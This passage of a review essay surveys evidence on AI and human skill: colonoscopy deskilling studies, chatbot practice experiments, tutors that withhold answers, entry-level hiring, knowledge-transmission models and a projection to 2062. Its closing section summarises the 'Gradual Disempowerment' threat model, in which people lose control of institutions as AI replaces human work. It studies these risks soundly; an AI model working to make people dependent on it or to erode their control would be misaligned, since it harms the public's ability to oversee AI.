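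Each doctor also did few unaided examinations, averaging 42 before and 34 after. The five women account for about two-thirds of the fall. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates also fell most at centres where they had started high. In UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the physician Shazia Siddique interprets this as evidence that AI puts the best performers at the greatest risk. Chance would produce the same pattern, though, because doctors tend to do less well in the three months after an unusually good three months.

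Two later studies found no deskilling. One, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors at a single Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the study included no beginners and that some of the AI system's developers had worked on the study.

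A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noted that doctors in that study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The system may have drawn their attention to trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate is a poor measure of what matters to patients.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

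| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did no better or worse at the end than at the start. But by then they had gained well over a year of experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The figures for the experienced doctors are more reliable, and they make a fall as steep as the one in the Polish study unlikely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

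Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that this effect wears off once doctors stop using it. That may be right, but the Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection held up for three years. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. On this evidence, AI might make some experienced doctors less alert for a while, but nobody has shown a lasting loss.

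### Doctors who trained with AI

Only one study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), has compared doctors who learned colonoscopy with and without AI. It covered six newly trained doctors in Poland, three trained each way. In their first 1,000 examinations without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, though many of the times are missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught the AI-trained doctors to inspect the bowel closely.

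This result is the opposite of non-acquisition, but it comes from just three doctors in each group, who were not randomly assigned. Earlier research found detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points regardless of their training. The 6,000 patients make each doctor's figure more precise but do not make up for the small number of doctors.

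The trainees also did most of the work themselves, steering the camera through at least 500 supervised examinations while the AI system pointed out growths, much as a teacher would. A learner has far less to do when a chatbot writes out the whole solution.

### Practising with a chatbot

Three groups of researchers have randomly assigned people to practise a skill with or without a chatbot, then tested them all without one.

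Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics lessons, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with their books and others with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. (A third group used a chatbot that gave only hints.)

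*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with a total of 1,222 American adults. Two used fractions, with problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and one used reading comprehension. About half of the participants had an AI assistant beside the problems, and in the fractions experiments they could type "answer?" to get the solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

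In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code with its own concepts and rules. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI. The quiz averages in the last row come from a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works.

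| Test without AI | Practised with AI | Practised without AI |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (Bastani and colleagues) | 27% | 32% |
| Fractions, first experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 71% | 77% |
| Reading (Liu and colleagues) | 76% | 89% |
| New programming library (Shen and Tamkin) | 50% | 67% |

The Turkish pupils who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had practised without it. The gap was about five points, because the exam was hard and marks were low. During practice, the chatbot group's marks had been 48% higher, so a teacher who saw only the practice would have thought they were learning more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes the same mismatch with logic puzzles, which people solved better with AI than they could afterwards without it.

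Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first experiment. To exclude people who could not do fractions at all, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

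In the second experiment, everyone solved three easy problems before the assistant appeared, and the researchers excluded people based on those problems. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, about 12% and 13%, so the 6-point gap in unaided scores is a better estimate than the earlier gap of 17 points.

Neither fractions experiment strictly measures failure to acquire a skill, because American adults have already studied fractions at school and ten minutes with a chatbot cannot undo that. The people without AI had just worked through similar problems, while many of the others had not. Motivation also played a part. People could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on getting them right. In the first experiment, those who had lost the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. In the second, the difference was small enough to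 be chance, but in the reading experiment those who had lost the assistant skipped 8%, compared with 1% in the other group. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before.

Shen and Tamkin come closer to testing non-acquisition, because the library was new to the participants. More than half of them had been programming for at least seven years, so non-acquisition is not limited to young people. The AI group was not significantly faster. According to Anthropic, the groups' quiz scores differed most on debugging, the skill of finding where code goes wrong and why, which people need when they check AI-written code. Bainbridge had a similar worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand, though here the problem appeared after half an hour.

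### Asking for answers

How people used AI seems to matter a great deal. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the assistant, solved 89%.

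The people who ignored the assistant (89%) cannot have learned fractions from it, so they probably beat the group without AI (77%) because they were more able or more determined to begin with. The people who asked for hints may have had some of the same advantage, so the other figures should be read with care. All the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but such a short test could miss a real difference.

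Shen and Tamkin watched every participant's screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people asked only about concepts, or had AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood. Average quiz scores for these patterns ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people left most of the writing or debugging to AI, and the averages ranged from 24% to 39%. The groups were tiny and participants chose how to work, so the patterns themselves may not explain the difference in scores.

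Some experiments have found that learning with AI does no harm, or helps. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who learned programming with an AI code generator did as well without it as beginners who had learned without one, both immediately and a week later. They had to modify code by hand during the training, which may have given them enough practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. When tested without an assistant, people who had been given access to one earlier scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gain went mainly to people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer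 had access.

So the better-supported claim is that people learn less when AI does the part of the work that would have taught them something, and that many people use it that way if nothing stops them. It would be wrong to conclude more broadly that people who learn with AI end up less able without it.

### Months and years

Most of these experiments ended on the day they began, but in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students took a second test after 48 hours. By then, 41% of those who had used ChatGPT could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of those who had worked alone. Failing to recall code doesn't mean a student can't write it, but the AI group also scored lower on the whole quiz both times.

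*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a longer experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. After three months, the lawyers did a task without AI. Senior lawyers who had been working with AI outperformed those who had not. Junior lawyers who had been working with AI did no better on average than those who had not, but their work was more often either good or poor. AI may therefore have helped some of them to learn and allowed others to avoid learning. If this pattern is general, people who learned their profession before AI could gain the most from it, and a profession-wide average would hide the newcomers who are falling behind.

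Yao's data cover the longest period, from 2018 to 2025, and include 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. The site does not show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. People who joined the site later showed more of these signs than people who joined earlier. However, the shift did not coincide closely with the release of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in 2021 or ChatGPT in 2022.

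Among most users, an AI-like pattern that was one standard deviation stronger was associated with about 18 rating points less improvement after ChatGPT's release, or 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant link among users who had entered elite contests that ban AI. The difference between ordinary and elite users was close to zero among people who joined before AI tools existed and greatest among those who joined after.

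Among the newer users who reached the ICPC, a university contest, a larger shift towards the AI-like pattern was even associated with higher team scores. Yao attributes this to qualifying rounds without AI, which let through people who use it to learn and stop those who use it to avoid practice. That is plausible, but talented programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, so the pattern may partly reflect talent. Nobody supervises the Codeforces contests, and people who cheat with AI there would have ratings above their real ability.

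None of this research follows a cohort from childhood. Children who started school at six in autumn 2023, after ChatGPT's release, will turn 18 in about 2035. Until then it will be hard to say whether losing a few points in a lesson adds up over twelve years. The losses might add up, because pupils who never master fractions struggle with algebra, as Liu and colleagues point out. They might disappear, since a programmer who learned little about a library in half an hour could learn the rest the following month, when a project required it. Even in 2035, curriculum changes will complicate comparisons with earlier pupils, as they did with calculators.

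Some people learning now expect the loss of skill to be permanent. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, one participant expected never to be "as good at programming as someone who grew up without artificial intelligence".

### Tutors that withhold answers

The third group of Turkish classes practised with a chatbot called GPT Tutor. Like the ordinary chatbot, it ran on GPT-4, but its instructions included the correct solution to each problem and pupils' common mistakes, and it was told to give hints without giving the solution away. Practice marks were 127% higher than in the classes with books. According to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, exam marks were only 0.4 points out of 100 lower than in those classes, which is practically the same. The hints therefore prevented almost all of the measured harm, but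 pupils learned no more than they would have from their books.

Hints may help more when people would otherwise have no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people worked on algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although the difference between the ChatGPT and human tutor groups could have been due to chance. The Turkish pupils in the comparison classes had books and a recent lesson on the topic, so a tutor had less to add.

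GPT Tutor also benefited from supervision, because a teacher and another member of staff made sure that pupils did not open other websites. A pupil doing homework can close the tutor and ask an ordinary chatbot instead. For that reason, Liu and colleagues expect tutors of this kind to help only marginally.

Schools could instead rely on exams without AI to give pupils a reason to learn. The Turkish exams counted towards pupils' grades, yet the most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" Practice counted too, so pupils could gain marks immediately by copying answers. Yao cites an MIT committee's suggestion that courses allow AI freely in assignments if the main assessment bans it. Pupils would then gain little by copying, but they would still have to notice when they were not learning. The Turkish pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but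 did not think they had learned less.

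## Entry-level jobs and the passing on of expertise

The people in these trials all had a task to practise on, with or without AI. In most professions, people get that practice in their first job. A junior accountant checks ledgers for a senior one and, over several years, learns how the senior decides which odd figures to follow up with a phone call. If the senior gives the ledgers to an AI system instead, the senior keeps the skill and may get more done, but no junior learns the job, and the skill is lost when the senior retires.

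Economists use the term tacit knowledge for practical know-how that people cannot fully put into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) gives investment banking as an example. Filling in a financial model is largely a standard procedure, but choosing the right model or noticing an anomaly that the procedure would miss takes judgement. Juniors absorb this judgement by doing routine work alongside someone who has it. People need the same judgement to check an AI system's work.

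Some evidence suggests that working side by side helps pass on expertise. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues on a large American company that closed offices and later ordered staff back. Younger engineers got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire them away, so the company did not keep all the benefit of training them.

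### Novices and experts

In Ide's model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. All novices start out the same, but experts differ in skill. Everyone can see who the best experts are, but only someone who works with an expert can learn how she does her work. A novice who works for an expert has the same skill as that expert in the next period.

An expert can produce only if a fixed set of routine tasks gets done. Machines do some of these tasks and novices do the rest, and each expert needs more than one novice. Since there are as many experts as novices, only the best experts get novices, and the rest produce nothing and teach nobody. Each generation therefore has more people with the best experts' skills, which makes the economy grow.

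Novices compete for the best mentors by accepting lower pay, but wages cannot fall below zero. Novices also cannot borrow against their future earnings to buy a place with a top expert, because a lender could not verify what they had learned or repossess it if they failed to repay. They can offer only their labour. Ide interprets a zero wage loosely, to include unpaid placements in restaurant kitchens and the very long hours that junior bankers work for their pay. The limit on wages could help explain why some leading banks and consultancies accept 1% of applicants or fewer, though these firms also select for ability.

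If machines become able to do some of the novices' tasks better than the novices can, output rises at once. The machines improve every team's work. The top experts also need fewer novices, so the others go to work for less skilled experts, who can then start producing. Every novice still has a job, but some learn from weaker mentors, become weaker experts and pass on less to the next generation.

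An invented example shows both effects. It has eight novices and eight experts, one with a skill of 30 and seven with a skill of 10. A team's output equals its expert's skill. Each team needs four novices at first, then only two once machines take over half the novices' tasks. For simplicity, the machines are free and only as good as the novices they replace.

| | Four novices per team | Two novices per team, plus machines |
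|---|---|---|
| Skills of the experts who produce | 30, 10 | 30, 10, 10, 10 |
| Output, first generation | 40 | 60 |
| Skills the novices acquire | four at 30, four at 10 | two at 30, six at 10 |
| Average skill of the next experts | 20 | 15 |
| Output, second generation | 60 | 80 |
| Growth between generations | 50% | 33% |

Automation raises output in both generations, but output then grows more slowly. Although no expert lost any skill and no novice lost a job, the average new expert has a skill of 15 instead of 20, because only two novices learned from the best expert instead of four.

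An economy this small stops improving once everyone has a skill of 30. Ide assumes instead that there are always a few people with much greater skill, so growth can continue indefinitely. In the long run it depends on how many novices each expert takes:

growth factor per generation = (novices per expert)^θ

The exponent θ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when exceptional experts are less rare. In Ide's own illustration θ is 0.5, machines are twice as productive as novices, and automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth falls from about 30% to about 10% a generation. With these values, Ide's formula gives:

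output with automation ÷ output without it = 1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84^t

Here t is the number of generations since the change. The 1.41 comes from better machines, the 1.19 from the extra experts who can now produce, and the 0.84 from the slower spread of skill. Output is 68% higher at first, 41% after one generation and 19% after two. It is about the same after three and 16% lower after four. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that automation could look like a success for a long time before the loss outweighed the gain.

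In Ide's model, the best experts automate too much because wages cannot fall below zero. Their novices already work for nothing and would pay to keep their places, but they cannot, so the experts have no reason to consider what the novices and the people they would later teach would lose. Ide shows that automation can therefore leave society worse off overall if one gives enough weight to future generations.

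### When automation spreads skill faster

Ide's result reverses if AI lets the best experts take on more novices. In the eight-person example, automation cut the number of novices the best expert taught from four to two. If the machines also saved her enough supervision time to run three projects at once, she would teach six novices, and skill would spread faster than before automation.

But an expert would have to save an unusually large amount of time to run three projects. If her supervision time is the sum of the time she spends on each task, halving the number of novices per project could at most double the number of projects, and only if the machines needed no supervision. She would still teach no more than four novices. For the result to reverse, the machines must speed up the whole project, including her work with the remaining novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative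 AI fits the loss of novice positions better than this kind of expansion.

A technology can also create new work for novices. Spreadsheets took over arithmetic that clerks used to do, but they gave junior analysts complex formulas to audit. Automation does not harm learning if it removes only tasks that teach nothing. An expert with fewer novices may also teach each of them better. AI might itself pass on tacit knowledge by giving novices many examples and answering their questions. Ide leaves this possibility for later work.

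### Knowledge that a whole profession shares

In Ide's model, each novice learns from one expert. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider knowledge that a whole community builds and shares. In their model, a good decision requires both this general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and people gain both through the same effort. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give the example of a doctor working through a difficult diagnosis, who learns about the patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to medical knowledge.

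When an AI system gives a doctor good advice about a patient, the doctor gains less from working to understand the case. The doctor's decisions improve, but doctors as a group learn less from them. As their shared general knowledge shrinks, that work becomes even less worthwhile, because facts about one patient are hard to use without a general understanding of disease. No single doctor has much reason to prevent this, since the benefit of adding to shared knowledge goes mostly to other people.

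Acemoglu and colleagues show that if people reduce their effort readily enough, and AI advice is accurate enough, general knowledge can eventually disappear, which they call knowledge collapse. More accurate advice can therefore make people worse off in the long run, while better ways of pooling what people learn always help. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a policy of temporarily banning AI agents while public knowledge recovers, then permanently capping their accuracy.

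Kallel and El Louadi object that collapse depends on how sharply effort falls, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate. They offer a simplified version of the model:

next period's knowledge = (1 − δ) × current knowledge + λ × effort

Here δ is the share of general knowledge that fades each period, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds. If a tenth fades and effort adds 0.08, knowledge settles at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the gains equal the losses. If AI leads people to cut their effort by 5%, knowledge settles at 0.76. If they cut their effort by half, knowledge falls to 0.4, and further once its loss discourages effort. People might keep up their effort out of curiosity or because their profession expects it, so the response could differ a lot between fields.

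The most relevant evidence that Kallel and El Louadi cite comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may be doing the same thinking in private, or using the time they save on harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi argue that their central mechanism would fail if programmers regularly used the saved time for work that added to public knowledge.

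Kallel and El Louadi also question the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI generates some knowledge, and in that version the stock of general knowledge can still fall to a low level, but not to zero. AI's recent results in mathematics make it harder to assume that its contribution will stay small. But for oversight, it also matters whether people understand what AI has discovered.

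In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins makes a different objection, that the model has no overlapping generations. Each cohort consists of identical people who make one choice about effort, and Robbins argues that including older people would change the results on stability. The gap is serious because people who trained before AI could keep adding to shared knowledge and teaching for decades. But according to Ide's argument, they can pass on their tacit knowledge only if juniors still work with them.

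### Are employers hiring fewer young people?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed employment figures in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 jobs for every 100 at the start, instead of 110). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

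Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young people's employment fell where workers mostly used AI to do tasks for them, but showed no similar pattern where workers mostly used it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that entry-level employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on knowledge from formal education, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. AI may therefore be replacing what juniors learned in college while making what seniors learned on the job more valuable. If so, employers are cutting the entry-level jobs where people gain the knowledge that employers increasingly want.

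AI may not be the cause, however, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved this to 9 points, but the adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect if AI is best at the things people learn in college.

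The timing also makes the decline hard to interpret, because the most exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. But they had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years after that. The payroll sample also over-represents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in that sample but only 2 in a large national survey, where it could be due to chance.

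Remote work could also explain some of the decline. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in their payroll data. Whether the cause is AI or remote work matters less for the passing on of expertise, since remote work also keeps juniors away from experienced colleagues.

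The French evidence also points to hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Departures have also fallen, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and observes that jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate.

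A weak labour market may be part of the explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American employers have hired workers of all ages at lower rates since 2022, in the jobs least exposed to AI as well as the most exposed. A general slowdown may hurt young people most because more of them are looking for a first job. Among young workers, however, a gap in hiring between more and less exposed jobs also opened after 2022. Ide reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found widespread use of chatbots in Denmark but little measurable effect on earnings. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, and warns that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

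These findings are partly compatible, because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce and hiring could fall sharply for them without much effect on total employment. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI is responsible. On present evidence, fewer young people in the United States and France are starting work in the jobs most exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause.

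### How to tell whether training has suffered

Entry-level hiring is an unreliable measure of how much young people are learning. When hiring falls, those who miss out on one job may find another with an equally good mentor. And in Ide's model, expertise spreads more slowly even though every novice keeps a job. Ide therefore wants researchers to track which firms and mentors juniors end up with. So far there are only anecdotal reports that some American graduates are going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

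Evidence from earlier recessions suggests that moving to weaker mentors can matter. Ide cites Oyer's finding that economists who looked for their first academic job in a weak market started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research. Arellano-Bover found that people who entered work when the economy was weak had lower skills as adults, even though they had spent longer in education. If AI pushes juniors towards weaker mentors, similar effects should appear among people who started work after 2022.

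Researchers would also need to know what juniors do once they are hired. A trainee lawyer who used to draft contracts and get them back with corrections may now send an AI draft to a partner, who corrects it without sending it back. The firm's payroll would look the same, but the trainee would see fewer corrections. Researchers could detect this change from records of who drafts and who gives feedback, years before it affected the firm's work.

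The most direct evidence would come from testing people without access to AI. Researchers could give the same problems, some with hidden errors, to people who started work in 2018 and people who started in 2024, testing each group after five years on the job. The hidden errors matter because supervising AI requires finding errors. If the later starters did worse, and the gap was widest in occupations where AI had taken over junior work, that would be strong evidence that training had suffered.

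Such a test would have to allow for changes in whom firms hire. Suppose a firm used to hire ten trainees, who averaged 70 on the test after five years, with the best five averaging 80. If the firm now hires only five people, all as able as those best five, and they average 74, its trainees appear to have improved even though they have learned less than equally able trainees did before. Researchers would therefore also need to measure ability at the time of hiring. People who started in 2024 will not have five years' experience until 2029.

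## How long people trained before AI will remain: a projection to 2062

It will be decades before anyone can test people who have spent a whole career working with AI, but simple arithmetic can show how quickly those who trained without it would retire. The projection below is illustrative because nobody has measured the two quantities that matter most to it: how much unaided skill newcomers fail to acquire and how fast experienced people lose theirs.

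Suppose people in a profession work from age 25 to 64 and the same number start every year, so that the workforce has 40 cohorts of equal size. Suppose also that everyone who started by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, learned the work without AI, and that nobody who started later did. One cohort retires each year, so:

share who trained unaided = (2062 − year) ÷ 40

People who trained unaided may still get rusty. If each of them loses 3% of their remaining skill every year after 2022, the profession's supply of unaided skill, compared with 2022, is:

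effective supply = share who trained unaided × 0.97^(year − 2022)

| Year | Trained unaided, all ages | Effective supply | Trained unaided, ages 50–64 | Trained unaided, all ages, if a tenth of newcomers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2032 | 75% | 55% | 100% | 78% |
| 2042 | 50% | 27% | 100% | 55% |
| 2047 | 38% | 18% | 100% | 44% |
| 2052 | 25% | 10% | 67% | 33% |
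| 2057 | 13% | 4% | 33% | 21% |
| 2062 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Over the first twenty years, turnover and rust reduce the supply by about the same amount. Turnover alone would leave 50% of the original supply in 2042, and rust alone would leave 54%. Only turnover eventually reduces the supply to zero.

The people who sign off other people's work are mostly senior. If they are between 50 and 64, then until 2047, when the youngest pre-AI cohort turns 50, all of them will be people who trained without AI. A board that looked only at how its senior staff had trained would see no change for 25 years, although the share of the whole workforce that trained without AI would have fallen to 38%. Among senior staff, that share would then drop from 100% to zero in 15 years.

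By then it would be late to respond. If the profession noticed the first AI-trained seniors in 2048 and made every newcomer train unaided from that year on, the first of those newcomers would turn 50 in 2073. From 2062 to 2072 no senior staff would have trained unaided, and it would be 2087 before all of them had.

In the last column, a tenth of each year's newcomers from 2023 on learn the work without AI. The share of people who trained without AI then levels off at 10% instead of falling to zero. If these people also lose 3% of their skill a year, the effective supply settles at about 6%, since on average they would have been out of practice for about twenty years.

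### How much depends on the assumptions

The 2022 cut-off is too early for skills that people learn at school, such as writing. Someone who left school at 18 in 2022 had no chatbot there and will not start work in this profession until 2029, so for these skills every date in the table should be seven years later. The cut-off is too late for judgement that takes ten years of practice to form. Only people who started work by about 2012 had those ten years without AI, so the senior share would begin to fall after 2037.

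The most pessimistic assumption is that newcomers acquire no unaided skill. The Polish doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI did at least as well without it as their colleagues, and people who asked chatbots for explanations often learned normally. If newcomers acquired half the skill, the supply in 2062 would be 50% before counting skill lost through disuse. The 3% annual rate for that loss is also only a guess. At 1% a year, effective supply would be 68% in 2032 and 41% in 2042.

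Changes in hiring can make the shares misleading. If the profession had halved its intake after 2022, people who trained without AI would make up 67% of the workforce in 2042 instead of 50%, because fewer young people would have joined. The number of people who trained without AI would be the same in both cases.

### Shifting baselines

Someone who joins the profession in 2045 will judge what is normal by the colleagues she finds there. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem, shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation measures decline from the conditions it first knew, so it overlooks earlier losses. The psychologist Peter Kahn calls a closely related idea environmental generational amnesia. In *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, Kahn (2026) argues that children take the natural world they grow up with as normal, even if it is already badly degraded.

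In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, which contained 77 measures of how people of different ages saw environmental change. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, older people remembered a richer environment or perceived more decline. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers counted over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did.

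The pattern is consistent, but all the studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot separate the effects of age and birth cohort. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was, though Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. Researchers who found no difference by age may not have published. The review also counted results by direction, without considering their size.

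In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,018 people in Harbin, China, about a district where a new town had replaced farmland and marsh, and compared their beliefs with official records. The number of fish species in the river had fallen from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020. Most respondents judged the changes in green space, water quality and fish correctly. People who had known the area longer knew more about it, but age made no significant difference.

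That result narrows the idea, because what people know about the past seems to depend on whether they were there and paid attention. A 60-year-old who moved in last year has no advantage. Likewise, someone who enters accountancy at 45 in 2030 will have no memory of the profession before AI. People who were there can also forget. Some Harbin residents who had lived through the decline said conditions had simply improved, which Gao and colleagues call personal amnesia.

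Institutions can also adopt a recent baseline. In 2012 the British government's conservation advisers set restoration goals for Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, using data from the previous ten years. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, this ignored two centuries of loss, and the goals left out the restoration of fish communities. A medical regulator could make the same mistake in 2055 if it defined competent unaided diagnosis by average performance over the previous decade.

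Loss of skill is harder to see than loss of fish, because catches eventually shrink when fish disappear, but a profession's work can improve while its members lose skill. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026), a philosophical argument rather than an experiment, gives the example of schools receiving cleaner essays and hospitals more complete discharge summaries. The loss appears later, when a student can't defend a claim or a clinician can't reconstruct the reasons for a recommendation. Newcomers might therefore expect better finished work than their elders did, while expecting people to be able to do less alone.

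Long periods without trouble could add to the complacency. In the formal model of Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, people estimate the risk of a serious AI failure from how often they have seen one:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × (1 after a crisis, 0 after a quiet year)

Here λ is the weight people give to the latest year. If λ is 0.1 and people first estimate the risk at 20%, ten years without a failure lower their estimate to 7%. Because they feel safer, they delegate more and practise less, which raises the true risk by making them less able to cope when a failure comes.

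This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from data. Meng acknowledges that people who understood how the danger builds up might not find quiet years reassuring. The model also assumes that gaps in ability compound faster than ability fades, which accounts for much of the result. But the mechanism is believable, and something like it happened in aviation when regulators took comfort from airspeed failures that had ended safely.

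### Gradual disempowerment

A decline in skill would matter more if it were part of a wider loss of influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control over their societies without any AI system trying to seize it.

Their argument begins with the claim that the economy, culture and the state now serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to educate them, and one with a human army has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order.

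If AI does most of the work, governments and companies lose that second reason to look after people. People also become less able to steer these institutions deliberately, because a strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI may help them do it more efficiently. The damage spreads because companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could end up unable to control resources or change outcomes, even if elections continued, and that this could eventually threaten human survival.

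They expect checks and balances to be of limited help. If AI put most people out of work, for example, a state could tax the AI companies and support everyone with the money. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue.

The evidence for this is mostly historical. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can become more independent of them, which is a precedent for one step of the argument. But labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI could replace human thought in general. This is a forecast about AI, so past data can't settle it.

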